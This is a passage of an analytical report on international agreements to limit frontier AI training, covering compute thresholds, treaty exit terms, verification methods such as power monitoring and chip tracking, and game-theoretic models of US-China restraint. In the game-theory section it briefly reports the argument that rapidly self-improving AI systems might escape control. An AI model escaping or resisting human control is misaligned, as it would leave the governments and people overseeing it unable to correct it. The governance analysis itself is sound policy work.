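| Bilge's treaty | Joint laboratory only above 10²³; ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden, even for the joint laboratory |
| The campaign group PauseAI's proposal | Safety evaluation above 10²⁵ | Allowed only if the evaluation is satisfactory |
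| Belfield | Advance scrutiny above 10²⁶ | Allowed without notice; tests before release |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Registration above 10²⁵; ban above 10²⁷ | Allowed once registered |

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, people could still use the existing Llama 3.1, but nobody could train it further with more than 10²³ FLOP, about 0.25% of the compute originally used to train it.

Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is a filter for selecting training runs, not a limit on their size. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention other proposals that set an "initial ceiling" of 10²⁵ FLOP, but add that crossing it leads to closer scrutiny.

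### How the limits would end

Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until safety research has a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that its methods work. They might also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored development project. They think meeting these conditions might take decades. Finke thinks the parties should agree on the conditions after they have seen how the limits affect safety research.

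| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, then two more if the parties agree |
| Who proposes changes | The technical body or the Executive Council | A new organisation set up during the first five years |
| Who must accept them | Every member of the Executive Council | The parties, or a chosen group of them |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |

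Scher and colleagues' draft favours the more worried government, because either the United States or China could keep the limits in place by refusing to relax them. Finke's draft favours the less worried one, because a government that wanted to resume training could refuse an extension and let the treaty expire.

A veto can also weaken a treaty over time. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless every council member accepted it. If algorithms kept improving and one member refused to lower the threshold, it would permit more powerful models each year.

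Finke's survey of arms control and environmental treaties found none that would end once a specified goal was met. Most set a duration or a procedure for dissatisfied countries to leave. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, had a 15-year term that could be extended, and allowed withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with six months' notice. Under the law of treaties, countries generally can't withdraw from a treaty without an exit clause unless its nature or the parties' intentions imply that they can.

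Finke compares several possible conditions:

- A fixed date is easy to verify but has little to do with safety. If companies expect the limits to expire, they can prepare to train much larger models the next day.
- A council of experts could judge the actual danger, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter most.
- A test of resistance to misuse is more concrete. In one example, no tester got a system to produce harmful output on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of attempts. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.
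- A period without AI incidents is weak evidence, because the limits themselves may explain it. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident.

Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest large AI data centre took about that long to build. If a country outside the treaty began to catch up, a member could leave before falling behind. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months' notice, which gives the remaining members more time to respond. Under their draft, a departing country would also have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that left because it felt threatened would have little reason to do that voluntarily. The draft allows force as a last resort against a country that builds superintelligence.

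### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets and would mean giving up useful AI abilities and America's technological lead. Finke estimates that America leads China by about seven months.

The largest loss from a halt could be medical. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei suggested that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short halt could delay treatments that would save many lives.

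Supporters of limits reply that much of AI's benefit would remain. Scher and colleagues would allow existing models and specialised medical research, and *Keep the Future Human* predicts that AI tools would remain an enormous industry under compute caps. This is a good answer for products that today's models can support, but a weaker one for discoveries that may need general models better than any that now exist.

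The disagreement over a halt depends partly on how much it would reduce the risk of human extinction and how many deaths the delay would cause. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that better AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. If a halt lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million of today's eight billion people on average, which would outweigh 13 years of delay. A reduction of a tenth of a point would outweigh about 16 months. Counting future generations would favour a longer halt, while any danger created by the halt itself would favour a shorter one.

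### Who would hold the power

A treaty that tracks chips and researchers gives governments tools they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the current course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control to limit abuse.

Their comparison is fair if the alternative is an unregulated race, but it is less informative about licensing, which could restrain companies without monitoring so much research. Their council also concentrates power to an unusual degree. The United States and China could together amend the treaty for every party and decide whether to admit new council members, while other countries could only make recommendations. A two-member council can act quickly, but other countries would have to trust two rivals to protect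 their interests.

An international laboratory raises a similar problem. Finke notes that it could become powerful relative to any single member state, which may deter governments from ever creating it.

### Research, secrets and cheating

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. They point to American law, which since 1946 has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created. Courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional when applied to private research. The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA, is a closer precedent for scientists consenting to limits. But AI methods have far more everyday uses than bomb designs, and the line between a better medical model and a better general one will often be unclear.

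The case for a research ban also depends on how algorithms improve. If new methods keep helping large training runs most, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found many past ones did, a low compute ceiling would by itself remove much of their benefit. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A ban limited to methods that make small training runs much more powerful would address that worry with less damage to other research.

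Inspections could also leak secrets. Under the draft, inspectors must protect what they see and may not take data away, but the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. A company in India or France would therefore expose its monitored training runs to two foreign governments. The list of approved methods limits the harm a little, since these runs shouldn't contain new techniques, but their training data could still be valuable or private.

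A halt might help whoever breaks it. Compliant countries would stop frontier training while a secret project advanced, and the project could gain more the longer the halt lasted. A country could also breach the treaty suddenly by using existing chips, without having to build hardware first. Destroying the chips would give other countries more warning, but would also end most of today's AI services. Scher and colleagues propose keeping the chips and relying on monitoring. They admit that leaders may have to choose between risking a rival's secret superintelligence and abandoning the treaty to build one themselves.

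### The case against any halt

Some people who take these dangers seriously would still reject a halt. One alternative is for the United States and its allies to stay ahead, slow their rivals and use the lead to make AI safe. This avoids having to trust China, but it also gives China a strong reason to race. The lead would have to be long enough for the safety work, and seven months may not be.

Another alternative is to let AI systems do the safety research. If they can do years of work in months, a short pause at the right moment might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. The dispute is partly about timing. Writing in 2025, they thought that running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. But leading developers now use their models for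 a growing share of AI research, so limits on training alone would probably achieve less than Scher and colleagues expected.

Opponents can also argue that defences will improve along with attacks, as they have for other technologies. Scher and colleagues doubt this for biological weapons, where attacking may remain much cheaper than defending. Even in computer security, attackers could have an advantage until everyone had repaired their systems.

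*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* falls between the two camps. It says restraint will probably be harder internationally than within one country, and questions whether some forms would be desirable in practice. But it doesn't rule out an extraordinary effort to achieve international restraint, because political support could change quickly as AI transforms the world, and governments could exert control through the narrow chip supply chain.

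Scher and colleagues propose reaching their halt in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems, and start sharing information about AI development. Next they would set up secure communication channels and warn each other before large training runs. Someone who rejects the halt could support all of these steps, since the ban on training comes later.

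## Checking that states keep an agreement

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write that the purpose of verification is to give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. For example, if the United States and China promised to warn each other before large training runs, the promise would be worth little unless each could tell when the other had skipped a warning.

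Enforcement comes after verification and may be the responsibility of a different body. The IAEA, for example, inspects nuclear sites, but governments act against a state that cheats, mainly through the UN Security Council. Verification reduces how much the parties have to trust each other, but they still need some trust because no method catches everything.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any stock of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. That gives inspectors three tasks:

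- keep declared chips within the rules
- bring newly made chips under watch
- find hidden facilities

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) judges a system of checks by its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst.

### Keeping declared chips within the rules

Inspectors can begin with simple methods. They can visit a declared data centre, count the chips, compare a random sample with the register, and install cameras so that nobody can move chips unnoticed between visits. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable today, but it takes a lot of staff. Permanent monitoring has a precedent in the START nuclear treaty.

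A camera can't show what a chip is computing, so inspectors also need measurements. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with each cycle, and inspectors can detect this with a meter on the incoming cable, without relying on the operator's equipment.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether power readings can reveal AI training. With five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. With a full day of readings, it detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found. In small-scale tests, training with that disguise took about two to four times as much compute. The method still needs testing at a real data centre,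 where other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

Sensors on individual chips give more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current of one Nvidia chip while it did permitted work, then flagged any readings that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings before acting on them. The first recording must also be free of tampering, because if the operator corrupts it, the monitor can miss training and give no sign that it is failing.

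Power readings identify the kind of computing work better than the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, but that the limit can become much tighter if inspectors also re-run the declared work.

Re-running is a kind of spot check:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, with the code and data it used in between.
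2. An inspector picks a stretch at random and repeats it on computers that both sides trust.
3. If the result matches the developer's next saved copy, the declared work probably took place.
4. Inspectors add up the chip-hours that all the declared work needed and subtract them from the hours available at the site.

The site passes if the chip-hours that inspectors cannot account for are too few for a forbidden training run. The margin of error matters because if inspectors can account for only 90% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the rest is as much as a secret data centre with 10,000 chips could do.

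*OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, points out that bit-for-bit replay is also hard to arrange on systems tuned for speed. Inspectors therefore have to accept near matches and decide how much difference to allow. A dishonest developer might also submit records of work it never did, so Baker and colleagues would add tests to catch fake records.

Another option is to monitor or limit the traffic between chips. Network taps, devices on the cables between servers, could record a sample of the data to compare with the declared work. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

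Scher and Thiergart see more immediate promise in limiting communication between groups of perhaps 128 chips. Network equipment could enforce the limit, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The chips could still be used to answer users' text questions, but the limit might block other permitted uses, such as generating video.

If all of this leaves too much doubt, the parties can switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first task solvable largely because the operator of a monitored site can cut the power to every chip from a single point. But a shutdown would also stop the site's legitimate work, so governments would be reluctant to order one on weak evidence.

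### Bringing new chips under watch

With a chip register, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. The parties would not send chips anywhere else, and would halt production at any plant that inspectors couldn't track.

Inspectors can manage this task even if the agreement covers small numbers of chips, because they follow each chip individually. States can't realistically evade the system with a secret factory for now, because a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. That could change if much simpler chips were enough to break the agreement.

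The political problems look harder than the technical ones. China would want assurance about factories in Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory, and the United States would want the same for the plants that make Huawei's chips. Inspectors from a neutral agency might be more acceptable to both, but each government would still have to let them in.

If tracking works, the search for hidden facilities gets much easier. Nobody could add new chips to a secret site, so inspectors would mainly have to find the chips that a state failed to declare when it joined.

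### Finding hidden facilities

Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which appears to count H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to their corporate owners, but its catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

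Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures relies on sales reports, company spending and analysts' estimates rather than tracing chips by serial number. An inspector couldn't use an estimate of how many chips Microsoft owns to locate any of them. Epoch AI also doesn't model smuggling explicitly, so some chips may be listed under the wrong owner.

The catalogue has grown since. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre list puts the list's coverage at 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. Most of these sites belong to companies that aren't trying to hide them, so the figure is a poor guide to how well anyone could find a secret one.

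#### What satellites and electricity records can show

In satellite images, large cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. A classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are a very small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and that smaller facilities might be found with more effort or with the methods of intelligence agencies. The perfect score above 10 megawatts may also overstate how reliable detection is. Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

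Electricity records can also help inspectors find data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and some hospitals. If inspectors looked for sites drawing 10 megawatts, the records could give them a list of suspected sites to visit. At 0.1 megawatts, the United States alone has millions of customers of similar size. Unlike satellite observation, which needs nobody's permission, this method depends on the electricity company's cooperation. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records.

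#### How low a ceiling can inspectors check?

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. The exact number depends on the hardware. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, while Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, imply that 10 megawatts there power about 12,000 H100-equivalents. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and achieves 40% of that speed, the facility's yearly output is:

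10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The table applies the same assumptions to other sizes and shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three possible ceilings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Signs outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
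| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, unusual on a building this small | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A site just small enough to escape the classifier could therefore break the 10²⁴ ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty within about three days. It would need four minutes to break the 10²¹ limit that Miotti and Wasil propose, and about eight years to reach the 10²⁷ limit in *Keep the Future Human*. Satellite images can help check a ceiling near 10²⁷, but they are nearly useless for one of 10²⁴, which a single container of chips could exceed in less than a year. Checking a ceiling that low has to rely on tracking chips and on people who are willing to talk.

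Even the higher ceiling is not completely safe. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A site of 100,000 could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months.

Inspection also gets harder over time. If better algorithms force the parties to lower a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations by two-thirds each year, within two years it will fall to what a 10-megawatt site can perform in a year. If hidden sites can also get new chips, which do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, this will happen in about 16 months.

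Developers may also learn to spread training over many small sites. This is a strong reason to track individual chips and protect whistleblowers instead of relying on searches for large data centers.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A large AI project is hard to keep secret because many people work on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding those at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Builders, electricians and suppliers would add to the number who might notice something wrong.

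Suppose 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 95%. With 30 people, it falls to 26%. A government can therefore protect a secret by choosing a small, loyal group and watching it closely. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, the work will probably require fewer people.

An agreement could make it safer for employees to report violations. Inspectors could meet employees regularly and in private, show them what their employer had declared, and ask whether it was true. The parties could limit the questions to a fixed list to prevent inspectors from using the meetings to collect trade secrets. Rewards and anonymous channels might help too. But these protections would be hardest to guarantee in states that punish dissent, where outsiders would need them most.

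Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's consent. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But an agency may refuse to reveal how it knows something, so other countries have to decide whether to believe it. Small states without strong agencies would depend on larger powers for this evidence.

### Combining methods that fail in different ways

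Baker and colleagues group the main verification methods into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. If fully developed, each layer could cover all the verification tasks alone. Using several together would provide more ways to catch a state that cheats.

If three layers each miss half of all violations and their failures are independent, together they will miss only one in eight. Real layers are never completely independent. A project inside a closely guarded military unit, for example, might evade both whistleblower programmes and interviews. But layers can also protect one another, because someone has to tamper with a power meter to fool it, and that person might talk.

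The methods also differ greatly in how soon governments could use them. Most of the estimates here are from Scher and Thiergart, and the view of methods that depend on personnel is from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | When it could be ready | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts and a register | Within a year | Access to sites and enough staff |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | With little preparation | Small, loyal teams may stay silent |
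| Secure monitoring devices fitted beside existing chips | About two to three years | Both sides must trust the device |
| Stronger security built into new chips | At least two years, and longer for the best versions | Old chips remain in use |
| Re-running work in a jointly trusted data centre | Possibly after years of cooperation | Neither side trusts the other's hardware |

If governments waited for an agreement in 2027 before starting this work, they would have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras and informants until about 2030. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This is reasonable for counting chips, but physical access is a poor substitute for technology that reliably shows what the computers are doing.

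### Confirming a claim without learning secrets

Inspectors need the developer's code, data and model weights to repeat part of a training run, and these are what a spy would most want. Baker and colleagues propose repeating it in a small data centre that both sides secure. The inspecting side provides and guards the computers so that it can trust the results. To limit what information gets out, the inspected side controls the surrounding room, including the cables and everyone who leaves.

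The inspectors might receive only a yes or a no. One such answer every day for a century would total less than five kilobytes, while the largest version of Llama 3.1 fills about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so nobody could steal the model that way. The hardware is the weak point because any company in the supply chain could have planted a hidden flaw. Scher and Thiergart think it might take years of joint work before two rival governments trusted the same computers.

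Inspectors can also postpone the sensitive part of the check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that monitor all data entering and leaving a data centre but keep only a hash, a short code calculated from the data. Nobody can practically reconstruct the data from a good hash. If inspectors later ask questions, the developer has to show that its declared work produces the recorded hashes, and any traffic it can't match suggests undeclared work.

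*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes in a commercial setting. A company that trains a model for a customer records hashes of intermediate results, the customer chooses which steps to check, and protected hardware repeats only those steps. The UK AI Security Institute has also used protected hardware in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Both are useful precedents, but neither involved a hostile government that possessed the chips. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, but such proofs still require too much computation for routine use in large training runs.

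Military work is harder to accommodate, because a rule that opened every large data centre to foreign inspectors would include those that run classified networks. Scher and Thiergart would reduce the problem by tracking only AI chips, since non-AI work accounted for more than 80% of data centre power use in 2024. They also advise governments not to put AI data centres on sensitive military sites.

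Some military AI would remain. Exempting it from the agreement would let a government run forbidden training under the exemption, but covering it would require generals to accept foreign equipment near their most secret systems. Power meters and limits on connections between chips might be a tolerable compromise, because neither requires inspectors to read any code.

Even those measurements may reveal more than the parties intend. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that better AI analysis will help inspectors detect violations but also infer other secrets from the same data. A government might therefore accept a meter today and object to the same meter a few years later.

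### How much doubt is acceptable?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

As Daley explains, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Moscow also had to consider that inspectors might spy. The two sides disagreed over other issues too, including inspection procedures and treaty language. The negotiations failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

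Negotiators of an AI agreement would face a similar choice. Suppose that satellites and electricity records pointed to 50 suspicious buildings a year, one of which held a secret training site. Inspectors who visited seven of them at random would have a 14% chance of finding it, and those who visited three would have a 6% chance. Good intelligence about which buildings to visit could matter far more than whether inspectors made three visits or seven. But opponents at home could attack either number as too low to catch cheats or too high to protect secrets, and both complaints would have some truth.

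The parties can make checking compliance easier by agreeing in advance how to respond to unclear evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating steps: ask for an explanation, investigate a particular site, demand closer monitoring, and then ask for a temporary shutdown or impose limited penalties. The parties would then discuss a false alarm before it could cause a crisis.

Negotiators could also follow the 1963 treaty and limit only what they can check. At first, that might mean banning only training runs above about 10²⁷ FLOP. This would be easier to verify than a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would permit every training run whose size is publicly known or estimated so far.

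## Whether states would join and comply

Even an agreement that inspectors could check perfectly would fail if governments preferred to stay out or expected to gain by cheating. The United States and China matter most, so Scher and colleagues build their draft treaty around a coalition led by the two.

### When restraint pays

Suppose each state can either restrain frontier AI development or race. The payoffs are invented, but they account for the possibility that a state racing alone also endangers itself.

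| Illustration | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US restrains** | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
| **The US races** | US 3, China 0 | 1 each |

In the earlier example with two developers, racing was the better choice whatever the rival did, so only a penalty could stop it. Here the best choice depends on what the rival does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

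Let p be the chance, in Washington's view, that China will restrain:

payoff from restraining = 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

payoff from racing = 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Restraining is better than racing when 4p is greater than 2p + 1, that is, when p is above one half. At 60% confidence, restraining is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, while at 40%, restraining is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8.

The threshold rises if being left behind would be worse for a state. If the payoff from restraining alone were −6 instead of 0, because the winner would dominate the loser, a government would need to be almost 88% confident that the other would restrain itself too. Without that confidence, both governments could race even if they agreed that joint restraint was best.

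Verification can make up for a government's lack of confidence in its rival. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a state that cheats early enough for the other state to resume development, which leaves both with a payoff of 1. With the other payoffs as in the table, a government then needs only 20% confidence that its rival will restrain development to justify doing the same.

In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors also have to remove the gain from cheating. In the developers' example, a side that cheats gets 4 instead of 3. If discovery leads both sides to race and get 1 each, a chance of timely discovery above one in three makes cheating worse on average than complying, and turns the dilemma into a stag hunt.

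Other states have to discover cheating before the cheater gains a decisive lead. The writer Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that a nuclear power can strike back after an attack, but a state that stopped developing AI can't retaliate by building its own superintelligence once a rival has switched one on.

### How beliefs about the danger change the game

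Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, give a condition that separates the two games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that develops it first gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to a careful pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, and any acceleration costs both countries c in added risk. Racing is best whatever the rival does if:

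(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20%, the left side is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. A government that estimates the added risk at 2 is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that estimates it at 3 is in a stag hunt, even though both face the same rival and technology.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses the same idea as a probability. If the other side holds back, a side that builds superintelligence alone risks disaster for a chance of winning. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, holding back is the better choice once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. The threshold is 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad, and 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good. The post treats a factor of nine as conservative because disaster probably means extinction. One reader objected that a leader who hoped superintelligence would extend their own life might value winning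 much more.

Whether a state should show restraint also depends on its position in the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their formulas for a winner-takes-all race between well-informed rivals imply that two equally matched states should both show restraint if catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state with an 80% chance of winning at equal effort should match its rival's restraint almost regardless of how bad catastrophe would be. The state behind should do so only if catastrophe is more than 3.1 times as bad as winning is good, because racing against a paused leader is its best chance of winning.

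This result suggests that China may need more convincing than the United States. But the calculation overstates the case for restraint because it assumes that if both states pause, one still wins safely, so nobody loses the benefits of advanced AI. Two contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that secret training, a large reward for coming first and the lack of a world authority can leave every state accelerating as the only stable outcome, though it accepts that results in formal models of races depend on the numbers used. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued for American leadership, objects that any government that takes powerful AI seriously enough to fear it will also see its military advantage. In the RAND formula, c and A − B would rise together.

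Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw the opposite conclusion from that argument. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a race towards it would also make a great-power war and loss of control more likely, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a small lead may not let anyone dominate, because a state that falls behind can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. They also argue that if AI systems rapidly improved one another, the leading country might lose control of them.

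These replies weaken the case for racing only if both governments accept them. If Beijing believes Washington would race no matter what China did, Beijing's best response in either game is to race too.

### Why compliance can get harder

An agreement to pause AI development may hold in its first year but not in its third. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that stops and a follower, six months behind, that secretly continues. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's advances and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after two years could catch up in 5.7 months.

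A country with less time to respond to cheating has to spend more on monitoring to deter it. In Gan's main example, for about 19 months both countries gain enough from cooperation to justify the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost extends the period to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The pause in Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, lasts five years.

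The direction of this result is more reliable than its dates. Gan's scenario assumes that an unrestrained race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe and that compute doubles every six months, faster than the nine-month doubling Epoch AI found in chip sales. It leaves out what a government might lose by letting foreign inspectors see its secrets. An agreement that stopped both sides from adding chips would lengthen the time left to respond.

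Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that joint restraint benefits states more than joint racing in the meantime. This favours agreeing early. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an agreement based only on verification might be easy to abandon suddenly, and seeks the design under which being the first to break the agreement least improves a state's chance of winning the race. By that standard, technical limits built into chips have an advantage over inspectors, who can only report what they find.

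### What Washington and Beijing say and do

In July 2026 President Trump told reporters that America's goal must be to "dominate the future" and that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period", according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). But The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails".

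Chinese president Xi Jinping devoted a quarter of a July speech in Shanghai to AI safety, according to Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing. He called for early warning and emergency response systems, and for AI to remain under human control. China also hopes to build alternative institutions for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Xi's statements fit a stag hunt better than Trump's do. However, a country that is behind in AI has little to lose by urging everyone to be careful.

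When Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September, Xi spoke again of human control, while Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign of continued opposition to guardrails. The summit still led to an agreement to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

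Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI on 19 November in Shenzhen, at their third summit of the year, according to BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

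Governments' actions are better evidence of whether they would join and comply than their speeches. China requires companies to register and test models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes its AI rules as the most extensive in the world. The early rules mainly concerned online information, so they show Beijing's ability to regulate more than its willingness to limit frontier training. The United States has no comparable federal law, and it tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit. Both governments have accepted talks, which require little of them, but neither has announced a limit on its own frontier training.

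The United States and China may also lack the staff to do more. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process". A new American president can also replace the officials who made the deal.

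### Rewards for joining

The obvious reward for China is access to better chips, as in Belfield's plan. The offer is believable because the United States already licenses such sales, but American policy has changed so often that China could reasonably doubt the access would last. Selling China chips could also make the agreement harder to enforce, since chips are what a country needs most to cheat. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Access to American models over the internet would be a safer reward because the United States could withdraw it, though Chinese developers could train their own models on those models' answers.

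Sharing the benefits of AI would reduce the fear of coming second. Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. A promise to share the gains after winning is hard to believe, because nobody could make the winner keep it. Joint ownership from the start is more credible, but the country that hosts the laboratory could seize it, and the other country would know this. The two countries might find it as hard to agree on where to put the computers as on who pays for them.

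Christoph suggests tradable permits in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-risk training runs, and developers would buy permits for their share. Safer developers would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP might require permits for 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a careful developer and 1.5 × 10²⁶ from a careless one. Auction revenue could pay for auditors and computing in poorer countries, which would give those countries a reason to join.

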